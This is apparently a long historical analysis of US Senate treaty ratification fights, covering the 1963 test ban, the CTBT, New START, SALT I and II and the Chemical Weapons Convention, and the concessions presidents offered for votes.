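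Several witnesses in 1963 warned that the safeguards might speed up the arms race. The administration had said it would carry out more underground tests than it had planned for the coming year. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, credited the tests since 1963 with making two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, far more effective against defended targets. An essay in The New York Review of Books from about 1970 called the treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion".

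The critics were largely right about the arms race. Their case was weaker on radioactive fallout, which had helped create public demand for a ban, because the United States and the Soviet Union did stop testing in the atmosphere. The treaty allowed underground tests with or without the safeguards, and the United States was already conducting them, so the safeguards cannot account for all 700.

It is plausible, as defenders of the safeguards usually argue, that the Senate would have rejected the treaty without the package as a whole, but this does not show that every part was necessary or that the testing had to last so long. Kennedy had promised underground tests only until a broader ban became possible. By then, the laboratories had relied on the tests for three decades, which probably made the tests harder to give up.

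Poole writes in the official history that the treaty neither led to a complete ban nor stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, and that none of the dire consequences the Chiefs had predicted occurred.

### Safeguards without tests

In 1990 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to approve two treaties limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons. Its resolution included a declaration calling for updated safeguards, among them "effective and continuing" underground testing, but Congress suspended all tests two years later.

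Bill Clinton needed a substitute for testing when he decided in 1995 to seek the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT). He relied on stockpile stewardship, a programme to check and maintain warheads with computer simulations and experiments, including some that use powerful lasers and X-ray machines. This was the first of his six safeguards. The next four covered the laboratories, the ability to resume testing, monitoring and intelligence. Under the sixth, he would be prepared to leave the treaty if the United States could no longer be confident in its weapons without a test.

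In 1999 Senate Democrats wrote the six safeguards into the resolution of ratification as conditions binding on the President. Joseph Biden explained that Clinton's policy statements could not bind later presidents. The conditions were legally much stronger than Kennedy's letter, but they won few votes. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition to the treaty, said he had no problem with the safeguards, and the Senate adopted them by unanimous consent.

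General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the chiefs supported the CTBT "with the safeguards package". Four former chairmen also backed it, but six former defence secretaries opposed it. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told senators in *Richardson Testimony on Stockpile Stewardship Program* (1999) that the stewardship program was already keeping the arsenal reliable without nuclear tests.

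The laboratory directors were more cautious. They said they were confident they could maintain the arsenal, but that much of the equipment was unfinished and success depended on years of steady funding. Paul Robinson of Sandia said that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty. Opponents used these qualifications against the treaty. In a Senate floor speech, Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas called the new diagnostic tools "still unbuilt and unproven".

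In 1963 Kennedy could offer the laboratories underground tests to replace atmospheric ones, whereas Clinton could offer only a research programme whose results no careful scientist could guarantee.

### The vote of October 1999

Much of the detailed account of the CTBT's defeat comes from *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball 1999), written by a campaigner for the treaty. For two years, Helms had refused to take up the CTBT unless Clinton first submitted the Kyoto Protocol and the changes to the ABM Treaty. In July 1999, all 45 Senate Democrats called for hearings. In September, Democratic leaders and the White House planned a resolution calling for a vote by the following March. They considered that Majority Leader Trent Lott might call a quick vote instead, but thought it unlikely.

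Lott had already counted votes and was fairly sure he could defeat the treaty. He proposed ten hours of debate and a vote within about a week. The Democrats negotiated slightly better terms, and on 1 October they agreed to three hearings in the Armed Services Committee, 14 hours of debate, and a vote as early as 12 October. They accepted partly because they feared the treaty would otherwise be delayed until at least 2001.

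By 5 October supporters could see they were losing. Clinton asked for a postponement on 11 October, and the next day 62 senators signed a letter supporting one. But the Senate had set the schedule by unanimous consent, so it needed unanimous consent to change it. Some Republicans wanted Clinton to promise in writing not to seek a vote during the rest of his term. He refused, because circumstances might change and the promise might weaken the legal basis for observing the treaty in the meantime.

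Minority Leader Tom Daschle offered not to reschedule the vote "absent unforeseen changes in the international situation". That almost produced a deal, but Helms, Jon Kyl and a few others would not accept any delay. On 13 October a last procedural attempt to stop the debate failed along party lines. The treaty then lost by 48 to 51, with only four Republicans in favour and one senator voting "present".

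### Partisanship, preparation and substance

Kimball blames the defeat above all on partisanship. Lott put heavy pressure on Republican senators, many of whom distrusted Clinton after the Monica Lewinsky scandal. But hostility to Clinton cannot fully explain the defeat, because the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 under the same President and majority leader, and approved NATO enlargement in 1998 while the scandal was under way.

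There is good evidence that the Clinton administration prepared poorly for the CTBT vote. Clinton had appointed a coordinator to win support for NATO enlargement but did not appoint one for the treaty. Supporters needed about 15 of the 20 to 25 undecided senators, yet the White House began its main campaign only days before the vote. By then, Kyl and James Schlesinger, a former defence and energy secretary, were already lobbying Republicans against the treaty.

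Opponents say the treaty lost on its merits. The Heritage Foundation analyst Spring (2001) argued in *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that senators rejected it because nobody could verify or enforce it and because it threatened the American deterrent. The intelligence agencies had decided that their 1997 estimate of how well they could monitor a ban was out of date, and they had not finished a new one. Even Richard Lugar argued against ratification, though he regretted the rushed and politicized debate.

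The letter asking for a delay suggests that many senators were less hostile to the treaty than the final count implies. Since there were only 45 Democrats, at least 17 of the 62 signers were Republicans, and at least 13 of those voted no the next day. They would not support the treaty but did not want it defeated. Doubts about its substance probably kept it from winning a two-thirds majority, and Clinton's late start left those doubts largely unanswered. Partisanship better explains why the Senate held a vote that most of its members wanted to avoid.

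The laboratories received much of the promised money anyway. Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for nuclear weapons work between fiscal years 1996 and 2008, slightly more than presidents had requested. By 2009 officials had completed 13 annual assessments, and each time they found the arsenal safe and reliable without tests. Critics still complained of ageing factories and a loss of experienced designers.

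The United States has still not ratified the CTBT. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball warned that Donald Trump had threatened to resume testing after American officials accused China and Russia of secret low-yield tests.

### New START

The military had a stronger case for New START than for the 1963 treaty because it could point to a military benefit. In 1963 the Chiefs had argued that political gains outweighed the military losses. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that without New START, Russia would face no limits and the United States would know less about Russian weapons. He said his planners would then have to guess, and might build too few weapons or waste money on too many.

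Chilton also said the treaty's limits left the United States with a "sufficiently robust and flexible deterrent force". Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, addressed another Republican concern by testifying that neither the treaty's preamble nor Russia's separate statement on missile defence bound the United States. In July 2010 seven retired commanders of American nuclear forces wrote to senators in support of the treaty.

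Before the treaty existed, Michael Anastasio, the director of Los Alamos, had warned that rising costs and tight budgets put the basis of stockpile stewardship at risk, and George Miller, the director of Livermore, had said that cuts were eroding work on weapons simulations. On 1 December 2010, after the administration increased its planned spending, they and Sandia's director, Paul Hommert, wrote to John Kerry and Lugar. The directors welcomed the revised budget and said it would let the laboratories keep the arsenal safe and reliable.

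The letter helped senators who wanted evidence that the promised money was enough. It did not persuade Kyl, who voted no three weeks later. The directors were not neutral, since the budget would pay for their own laboratories, but they knew better than any senator what the work required. If they had called the money inadequate, they would have given the treaty's opponents one of their best arguments, so the administration had good reason to satisfy them before the vote.

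## SALT I, the Jackson amendment and the failure of SALT II

The Pentagon had said more openly what it wanted in return for its support in 1972, when Richard Nixon sought approval for two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union (SALT I). Nixon won approval for both within four months of signing them. Seven years later Jimmy Carter offered the critics of SALT II a new missile and a larger defence budget, but the Senate never voted on the treaty.

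### Two agreements, two routes

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but the Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for only five years while the two governments negotiated a longer-lasting agreement. In June 1972 the State Department (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate as a treaty and described the Interim Agreement as "limited in scope and time". Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement to both chambers as a joint resolution, which avoided the two-thirds Senate vote required for treaties.

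The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August. The Interim Agreement caused more trouble because its numbers favoured the Soviet Union.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine missiles allowed if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |

A country could add submarine missiles only by giving up older launchers, so the totals did not change. Published figures vary. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, gives the American submarine missile ceiling as 744, but the agreement's protocol sets it at 710. A Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) understated the overall gap, putting it at 2,130 to 1,710.

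The administration argued that American advantages outside the agreement made up for the gap. The United States had more long-range bombers, bases close to Soviet territory, and a lead in MIRVs, multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state who favoured high defence spending, replied that "you cannot freeze technology". The larger Soviet missiles also had more throw weight, or payload capacity, so they could carry more warheads than American ones once Soviet engineers had mastered MIRVs. Jackson was right that the American lead was temporary, since the Soviet Union successfully tested its first MIRV in August 1973.

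### Laird's terms

On 6 June 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to pay for a new missile submarine, later called Trident, and other offensive weapons. Nixon wanted the same weapons but disliked the threat. He feared that an explicit link would "start a hell of a fight" with liberal senators, according to a White House tape from that month transcribed in the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*. Secretary of State William Rogers worried that Jackson, on the other side, might want to wait for the defence budget before approving anything. They decided to tell senators that the agreements and the weapons were each justified on their own merits.

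According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), Laird still linked the agreements to new weapons when he and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Thomas Moorer, testified that their support was "predicated upon" money for Trident, a new bomber and cruise missiles. Congress funded the programmes that year, which annoyed some of the agreements' supporters. One complained in the Congressional Record that the limits on missile defences had removed most of the reason for new offensive weapons, many of which the military had designed to get past such defences.

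Laird and the Chiefs had also insisted on the right to build a missile defence site around Washington. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said on the tape that Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would approve it. Kissinger now called the demand a major mistake, because the United States had given up a better site in Montana to satisfy it. Congress never paid for the Washington site.

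### What Jackson asked for

Jackson's amendment to the joint resolution "urges and requests" the President to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet limits. It did not change the Interim Agreement. Woolf's Congressional Research Service paper *Arms Control Ratification* (2015) classifies the amendment as a guide for future negotiations.

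Nixon did not need Jackson's vote in 1972 but would probably need it later, because the next agreement was to be a treaty. The Pentagon history reports that senior officials considered Jackson the key figure. His demand also looked easy to accept, since it required nothing from Moscow at the time. The Baltimore Sun noted that the administration had shown no interest in equal numbers until the Foreign Relations Committee had approved the agreement without reservations. The administration then supported Jackson, who had also proposed language threatening to abandon the agreement if the Soviet Union built up its forces.

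The Soviet government was more concerned about the amendment. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger that Washington would suffer consequences "totally out of proportion to any possible gain". Kissinger answered that the White House was neutral. Dobrynin found this hard to believe because the Senate's Republican leader, Hugh Scott, had put his name to the amendment.

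The House had approved the agreement without the amendment by 330 to 7. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 to 35 on 14 September (the date given in Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*) and then passed the whole resolution by 88 to 2. A Richard Nixon Foundation log shows that Nixon and Jackson discussed the House and its leaders four days later. On 25 September the House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4, according to Voteview.

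The meaning of equality remained unclear. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) collects Jackson's explanations from the debate. On 3 August he wanted the same number of land-based and submarine missiles for both sides. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers, taking account of throw weight, and by 7 September he was including bombers. A negotiator could satisfy one definition but fail another, and Jackson was well placed to decide which one mattered.

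### The removal of the negotiators

Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September 1972. That morning he and Kissinger met Jackson in the Oval Office. The log in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 789, Conversation 4 (789-004)* lists among their topics the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose director had led the SALT I delegation, and the possible firing of Raymond Garthoff, a member of that delegation. It also lists the timing of the election and a possible job for Edward Rowny, an Army general.

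After Nixon's re-election, the agency lost much of its leadership. Its director, Gerard Smith, resigned, and Nixon chose the career diplomat U. Alexis Johnson to lead the next talks. A newspaper column reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Arms Control* (1973) reported that the White House was cutting the agency's budget by 30 percent, to $6.7 million, and had asked its division heads to submit their resignations. Rowny became the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks. According to the Pentagon history, Nixon gave Jackson "the unusual privilege" of selecting him.

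Garthoff later described all this as part of a bargain. In a memoir passage quoted in the blog post *cleaning house* (2010), he wrote that Nixon had agreed to replace the delegation and accept a version of the amendment in return for Jackson's support for the SALT agreements and Trident, which he had threatened to kill. Garthoff added that Jackson's home state also got a Trident base that the Navy had wanted to put in California.

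Garthoff lost his post in the purge, so he was not a neutral witness, and it is odd that a senator so keen on new weapons would threaten Trident. The tape logs support his main point, that Jackson discussed these jobs with Nixon. The log of another Oval Office meeting between them, in December, has headings for Jackson's recommendations on the agency, its possible elimination, and cuts to its staff and budget. But the logs list topics without recording what anyone promised. Nixon was also demanding resignations across the government that winter, and he and Kissinger had their own quarrels with the agency. Jackson may have won a concession that Nixon was already inclined to make.

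### Equal numbers at the negotiating table

The SALT II talks opened in Geneva in November 1972. The American delegation had instructions to seek equal numbers of land-based missiles and equal total throw weight. Jackson's amendment was only one reason for these instructions, since Laird and the Joint Chiefs wanted equal totals anyway. But the amendment made any other kind of deal much harder to defend in the Senate.

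Kissinger would have preferred to trade unequal advantages. In August 1974 he asked James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, whether the United States could accept a Soviet lead in launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVed launchers. Schlesinger rejected the idea because he cared most about Soviet throw weight. The Chiefs had also been firm on equal totals. In May 1973 Moorer wrote that equal totals, "even at the 2500 level", mattered more than any agreement giving the Soviet Union more launchers.

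That was roughly the existing Soviet total, and the United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers. Equality could therefore mean Soviet cuts, which Moscow resisted, or a high ceiling that allowed the United States to build more. Kissinger doubted that Congress would pay for the additional weapons. In November 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. Jackson then objected that the limits, though equal, were too high.

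Carter took office in 1977 wanting much deeper cuts. That February Jackson sent him a long memorandum asking for a tougher treaty, and in March Carter proposed going well below the Vladivostok levels. Brezhnev refused to discard what he had already negotiated. American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) describes how Carter had to settle for gradual progress, and he did not sign a treaty until 18 June 1979.

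SALT II set an equal limit on launchers that would fall to 2,250, so the Soviet Union would have had to destroy about 250. The equal limit met the plain wording of the 1972 amendment. But the treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles, a type the United States did not have, and left out the Soviet Backfire bomber. Jackson could say that the treaty failed his throw-weight test. In May, before the signing, he was already predicting that senators would amend it, according to the newspaper report *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II*.

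### Carter's offers

Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported an early vote count by Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip. He found 40 senators strongly for the treaty, 10 leaning towards it, 20 undecided, 10 probably against and 20 firmly against. If everyone else voted as expected, Carter would need 17 of the 20 undecided senators.

Paul Warnke, who had led the SALT II negotiations, was a target for the treaty's opponents. He was unpopular with hawks, and only 58 senators had voted to confirm him as negotiator in 1977. He had already stepped down in late 1978 to avoid distracting from the debate, according to *ACDA*, a short history by Krepon, a former official of the arms control agency.

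In June 1979, ten days before the signing, Carter approved full development of the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads. In September he chose a plan to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters to attack. The MX addressed a real worry about the treaty, that large Soviet missiles might destroy American ones in their silos. It also angered liberals. George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire had warned in March that they might oppose a treaty that allowed so many new weapons, and Carter could not spare their three votes.

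The administration undercut its offer by insisting it needed the weapons in any case. In a statement reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, an official said "all the increases we plan" would still be needed without SALT. This was a sensible defence of the budget, but it gave doubtful senators reason to think they could vote against the treaty and still get the MX.

The argument then moved to total defence spending. Carter had promised NATO to increase it by 3 percent a year after inflation. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat whose views on defence strongly influenced undecided senators, wanted about 5 percent. Kissinger, now out of office, told the Foreign Relations Committee on 31 July that he could support ratification only with a larger military programme, which he wanted Carter to submit before the Senate gave its consent. In September, without waiting for a vote on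 the treaty, the Senate voted for 3 percent growth in the coming fiscal year and 5 percent in each of the two years after that.

On 12 December Carter announced defense spending growth of more than 5 percent for the next budget and an average of over 4.5 percent a year for five years, which was close to Nunn's figure. A few days later Nunn and 18 other senators, most of them undecided, wrote to Carter with further concerns about the treaty and Soviet power.

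### The brigade in Cuba and the committee votes

A dispute over Cuba had meanwhile delayed the treaty by a month. On 30 August Frank Church of Idaho, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and a supporter of SALT II, announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade of some 2,600 troops there. Church faced a hard re-election campaign in a conservative state, and he said the Senate would not approve the treaty while the brigade stayed. Carter called the situation unacceptable. Officials then discovered that Soviet troops had probably been in Cuba since the early 1960s. The Soviet Union refused to withdraw them, and on 1 October Carter settled for more surveillance and a new military headquarters for the Caribbean.

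The Soviet brigade in Cuba had nothing to do with the limits in SALT II, but it gave undecided senators another reason to wait. The committee later adopted a condition requiring the President to affirm, before ratification, that Soviet forces there had no combat role.

By late October the treaty's prospects seemed to have improved. Guidry (1979), in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*, reported that it had cleared what might be its last major obstacle in committee, and that Majority Leader Robert Byrd was inclined to support it. On 9 November the committee approved it by 9 to 6, a 60 percent majority on a committee friendlier to arms control than the full Senate. John Glenn of Ohio was one of the Democrats who voted no. He had worried for months that the loss of listening posts in Iran would make Soviet missile tests harder to monitor, a concern that more defence spending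 would not have resolved.

The Armed Services Committee was more hostile. *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* reported that opponents leaked a critical draft by the committee's staff while Byrd was giving the committee about a week to study Carter's spending projections. On 20 December the committee voted 10–0, with seven abstentions, to adopt a report that found the treaty, as it stood, not in the country's security interests. The committee could not block the treaty, but its members included many of the senators whom the budget increase was supposed to win over.

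Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate. He did not withdraw the treaty, and he avoided a recorded defeat.

### Was SALT II already lost?

Rowny, who had retired from the Army in 1979 to oppose the treaty, estimated that it had about 55 votes in an interview the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers published as *Edward L. Rowny*. He called it "dead in the water" for months before the invasion. As an opponent, Rowny had every reason to say this, but his number is believable. It is only slightly higher than the 50 supporters and probable supporters Cranston counted in the spring, and both committee votes also support it.

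SALT II would probably have lost a Senate vote in December 1979, but it still had a chance of passing later. Supporters had defeated the killer amendments in the Foreign Relations Committee, Byrd was moving toward support, and a sizeable group of senators was still undecided. Some of them might have come over during a calm spring, though finding 12 more votes would have been hard in an election year with American hostages in Tehran. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended that chance and gave Carter a better explanation for the delay than a shortage of votes.

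### Why the payments bought so few votes

Jackson received most of what he wanted in 1972 and 1973, years before SALT II, the treaty he was supposed to help pass, and nothing obliged him to support it. By 1979 he was attacking SALT II for failing to meet the equality rule, and the general he had chosen for the delegation was testifying against it. The concessions to Jackson had eased the approval of Nixon and Kissinger's own agreement but made it harder for Carter to get SALT II ratified.

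Carter repeated the mistake with defense spending. He approved the MX before any senator had promised to vote for the treaty in return, and the Senate endorsed higher spending while the treaty was still in committee. Senators could then treat those gains as settled and ask for something else. Nunn may have been sincere in doing so. If he believed that Soviet power was growing dangerously, a larger budget addressed part of the problem but did not reduce his doubts about the treaty.

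Carter would have done better to make the spending depend on the Senate's consent to the treaty, but this was hard to arrange because he could hardly threaten to cancel a missile he had just called essential, and senators knew that Congress could vote the money without him. Public opinion was also moving towards higher defence spending, helped by the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group campaigning against the treaty. Senators who expected to get the weapons anyway had little reason to vote for the treaty in return.

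The offers had some effect. The Joint Chiefs testified in July 1979 that SALT II was a modest but useful step, provided the country also modernized its forces. Without the MX, their testimony might have been much less favorable. Weapons could satisfy the Chiefs, but many of the undecided senators distrusted the Soviet Union or Carter, and the events of that autumn deepened their distrust.

### Limits without a treaty

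The two governments largely kept to the SALT limits anyway. When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, both said they would continue to observe it. Carter promised to respect SALT II as long as Moscow did, and Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, continued the policy while accusing the Soviet Union of violations. He abandoned the limits in 1986, after SALT II would have expired. Shortly afterwards, a participant in the SALT I talks told the broadcaster WGBH that the Soviet Union had built no new missile silos since 1972.

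In October 1987 the Senate voted 55 to 44 to keep considering a proposal that would have required Reagan to resume complying with key parts of SALT II (*Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II*, Los Angeles Times, 1987). Eight years after the treaty was signed, its limits still had majority support but remained about a dozen votes short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty.

Informal observance of SALT II preserved its ceilings better than its cuts. The Soviet Union had no legal duty to reduce its launchers to 2,250 while the treaty was unratified, and it kept about 2,500. The senators who held out for a treaty that was tougher on Moscow thus left the Soviet Union with about 250 launchers that SALT II would have required it to destroy.

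## The Chemical Weapons Convention and Jesse Helms's demands

Bill Clinton made many of his concessions on the Chemical Weapons Convention to Jesse Helms, who was unlikely ever to vote for it, whereas Carter had made concessions on SALT II to win votes. Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in January 1995 and asked for something each time Clinton needed the committee to hold a hearing or a vote.

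Ronald Reagan's administration proposed the first draft of the convention in 1984, and George H. W. Bush's administration signed the finished text in January 1993, a week before Bush left office. The convention requires members to destroy their chemical weapons within ten years of its entry into force and to admit inspectors from a new Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to military sites and commercial chemical plants. Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993. Claiborne Pell's committee held nine hearings on it in 1994 but had not voted when the Republicans won control of the Senate that autumn.

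### The blocked ambassadors

Helms wanted to abolish three agencies and move their work into the State Department. His 1995 bill named the United States Information Agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Agency for International Development, as the Congressional Record shows. He expected to save $3 billion over four years. Clinton refused, and on 1 August the bill's supporters failed to end debate. They had 55 votes and needed 60, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 345*.

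Helms responded by stopping most of his committee's work. The Independent's *Helms takes the US diplomatic service hostage* reported that he had blocked 30 nominees for ambassador and 400 State Department promotions, and that nearly a sixth of American embassies had no ambassador. He also held up START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention. John Kerry of Massachusetts, who negotiated with Helms for the Democrats, complained in the Congressional Record that even a bill on Middle East peace now depended on a deal over the agencies.

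They reached that deal on 7 December 1995. Kerry accepted $1.7 billion in savings over five years, but the bill would not force Clinton to abolish any agency. In return, Helms released 18 ambassadors and four lists of promotions, and agreed that START II would reach the floor before the session ended. He also promised to begin hearings on the Chemical Weapons Convention in February and hold a committee meeting on it by 30 April. If the committee had not reported the convention by then, it would automatically go on the Senate's calendar, according to the Congressional Record.

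Helms had promised only that the committee would act. He told Kerry the committee could still amend the convention, report it unfavourably or ask for its renegotiation.

A week later the Senate passed the bill by 82 to 16 and confirmed the ambassadors. The Spokesman-Review's *18 Ambassadors Approved After Months Of Wrangling* reported that Helms thought the savings too small and vowed to keep fighting. The version negotiated with the House in 1996 would have abolished the arms control agency, as Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 672* shows, and Clinton vetoed it that April. Helms had given up his leverage for a bill that never became law, so he still wanted the agencies abolished when the convention returned to his committee a year later.

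### The vote that supporters called off

The committee met on 25 April 1996, five days before the deadline. Helms introduced his own resolution, but Pell and Richard Lugar replaced it with one that the administration supported. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) records a vote of 12 to 6 for the replacement and 13 to 5 to send the convention to the Senate, and Helms voted no both times.

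The committee's resolution had seven binding conditions and eleven declarations, most of which required little. The President had to certify that the United States could verify compliance effectively, but he had until 90 days after ratification to do so. He also had to report on discrepancies in Russia's figures for its chemical weapons. In one declaration, the committee accepted that the convention barred American troops from using tear gas against enemy fighters, even to protect civilians mixed in with them, and urged the Pentagon to look for alternatives.

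The Senate planned to take up the convention on 12 September. The day before, Bob Dole, then the Republican presidential candidate, wrote to Majority Leader Trent Lott that a treaty had to be "effectively verifiable and genuinely global". In the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), Pell said Republicans could offer two amendments. He expected one to delay ratification until the Director of Central Intelligence certified "high confidence" in monitoring, and thought the other would probably delay it until Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had joined.

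Pell said no director could honestly give that certification, because people can make chemical weapons in small spaces with simple equipment. The Republican majority could have adopted either amendment without any Democratic votes. The White House asked to withdraw the convention, and party leaders cancelled the debate. Helms later said the convention had lacked the necessary 67 votes.

### A deadline and a second negotiation

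Under Senate rules the convention went back to Helms's committee in January 1997, so Clinton had to bargain for its release again. This time he faced a deadline. The 65th country had ratified in October 1996, so the convention would enter into force on 29 April 1997, according to Environment Hawaii's *U.S. Senate Has Not Yet Ratified International Chemical Weapons Treaty*. Countries that missed the date could not sit on the OPCW's governing bodies or supply inspectors, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Senate Action on Chemical Treaty Puts Pressure on Russian Duma* explained. The deadline gave supporters a good argument for a vote, but it also strengthened Helms, who did not mind if the United States missed it.

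Clinton's officials negotiated with a group of Republican senators chosen by Lott. Joseph Biden, by then the committee's senior Democrat, spent more than 40 hours in meetings with Helms and their staffs. Biden asked the treaty's opponents to list every objection. He told the Senate that they listed 33 and that he and Helms settled 28 of them (Congressional Record, 1997).

The most valuable concessions came late. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of its April hearings lists only 23 agreed conditions. The five added afterwards covered search warrants, tear gas, chemical samples, business secrets and a cap on American dues. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention to a Vote*, said on 17 April that negotiators had settled the conditions on search warrants and tear gas that day, when the Senate also agreed to hold the vote.

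On 18 April Clinton announced that the arms control agency and the Information Agency would merge into the State Department. The Agency for International Development would stay separate but report to the Secretary of State. Congress enacted the plan in 1998, and the two merged agencies closed in 1999. None of the conditions on the convention mentions the reorganization, but the timing strongly suggests that it was part of the deal. It was an odd side payment, because it abolished the agency whose main job was to negotiate and defend treaties like this one.

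The agreement on the floor debate also favoured Helms. Senators would start from his resolution, which contained all 33 conditions, and the treaty's supporters would need a majority to strike each of the five they opposed. In 1996 opponents would have needed a majority to add such conditions. Biden complained that supporters could not offer milder substitutes.

Before the motions to strike, the Senate held a voice vote on the full resolution with all 33 conditions. The resolution failed, as everyone expected. Jon Kyl and several other Republicans had their "aye" votes noted in the Congressional Record (1997) so they could say they had supported a chemical weapons treaty with proper protections. The Senate had also just passed Kyl's bill tightening American law on chemical weapons. Both votes made it easier for senators to oppose the convention itself.

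### The 28 agreed conditions

The Senate adopted the agreed conditions together on 23 April. The table follows the numbering in the final text, so the procedure for violations, which was number 12 in the committee's April list, is number 13.

| Purpose | Conditions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting firms and citizens during inspections | 9, 16, 18, 21, 28 | Search warrants, no samples sent abroad, penalties if the OPCW leaks business secrets |
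| Limiting costs | 2, 3, 4, 14, 22 | A cap on dues, an independent auditor at the OPCW, no guarantee to pay for Russia's destruction of its weapons |
| Compliance and intelligence | 5, 10, 13 | Rules for sharing intelligence, regular reports, steps to take after a violation |
| Exports and foreign aid | 7, 15 | Continued export controls, limits on chemical defence aid |
| Military policy | 8, 11, 26 | Continued use of tear gas, better chemical defences, a review of how to respond to chemical attacks |
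| Powers of the Senate and the Constitution | 1, 6, 12, 17, 20, 23, 24, 25 | Votes on later amendments, the rule on treaty interpretation, the right to attach reservations |
| Other | 19, 27 | A finding on terrorism, a search for alternatives to burning American chemical weapons |

**Search warrants.** Any member of the convention can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. Under condition 28, if the owner of an American site refuses entry, the U.S. government must get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Routine inspections of declared plants need only an administrative warrant, which is usually easier to get. Biden said the convention had never threatened the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and that the condition only made this explicit. The condition could still matter, because a foreign government's suspicion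 might not satisfy an American judge, especially if it rested on secret intelligence.

Condition 18 forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Chemical companies feared that a sample could reveal a valuable process. But the rule means that other countries have to trust tests done in the United States. Another government could adopt the same rule, and one with something to hide would gain more from it than an American chemical company would.

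The convention bans riot control agents such as tear gas as a "method of warfare". Gerald Ford's 1975 executive order allowed American forces to use them defensively in war to save lives, for example when rescuing downed pilots. Clinton's officials had believed that the convention required changes to that order, but Condition 26 forbids the President to change it. The condition also required him to certify that troops could use tear gas in certain peacekeeping operations and in conflicts to which the United States was not a party, even against fighters.

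This was the administration's clearest reversal. Helms said that without it the convention "would never have come to the floor". It also came close to being a reservation, which the convention prohibits on its main articles, because another member state could have read it as narrowing the ban for the United States.

Under condition 5, American agencies must remove anything that could expose their sources before giving intelligence to the OPCW. Several agencies must approve each release, though the Director of Central Intelligence could waive the rules case by case. Lugar, who led the Republican supporters, said this was already American practice, according to the Congressional Record (1997). He also pointed out that American intelligence had helped nuclear inspectors in North Korea, so a slow approval process could hinder inspections.

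Condition 22 capped annual American dues to the OPCW at $25 million, with adjustments for inflation from 2000. The United States expected to pay about a quarter of the organization's running costs, so the cap allowed for a total budget of roughly $100 million. For ten years the President could exceed the cap to help pay for verifying the destruction of weapons and weapons factories. Under Condition 3, the United States would withhold half its dues if the OPCW did not set up an independent oversight office within 240 days of American ratification, though the first year's payment was exempt.

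Some conditions had more local aims. Condition 11 requires the Pentagon to prepare troops for chemical attack, but it also keeps a general in charge of the Army Chemical School and urges the Army to keep a training site in Alabama open until its replacement in Missouri is operating. Others stated opinions, such as Condition 19's finding that the convention would not have prevented the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The committee's summary of the conditions said that "no harm is done" by including it.

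### The five contested conditions

Helms called the remaining five conditions "key protections", while Biden called them killer conditions. Four of them would have made American ratification wait for events that the President could not bring about alone.

| Demand | Effect on the convention |
|---|---|
| Russia must ratify first and comply with its earlier chemical weapons agreements | The Russian parliament would have decided when the United States could join |
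| Countries such as Libya, Syria, Iraq and North Korea must join first | The governments most likely to want chemical weapons could have kept the United States out |
| The United States must refuse inspectors from countries such as Iran and China | Other members might have barred American inspectors in return |
| Members must change articles X and XI, on chemical defence aid and trade | The United States would have had to reopen a text that more than 70 countries had already ratified |
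| The United States must be able to detect violations with high confidence | No intelligence chief could have certified this |

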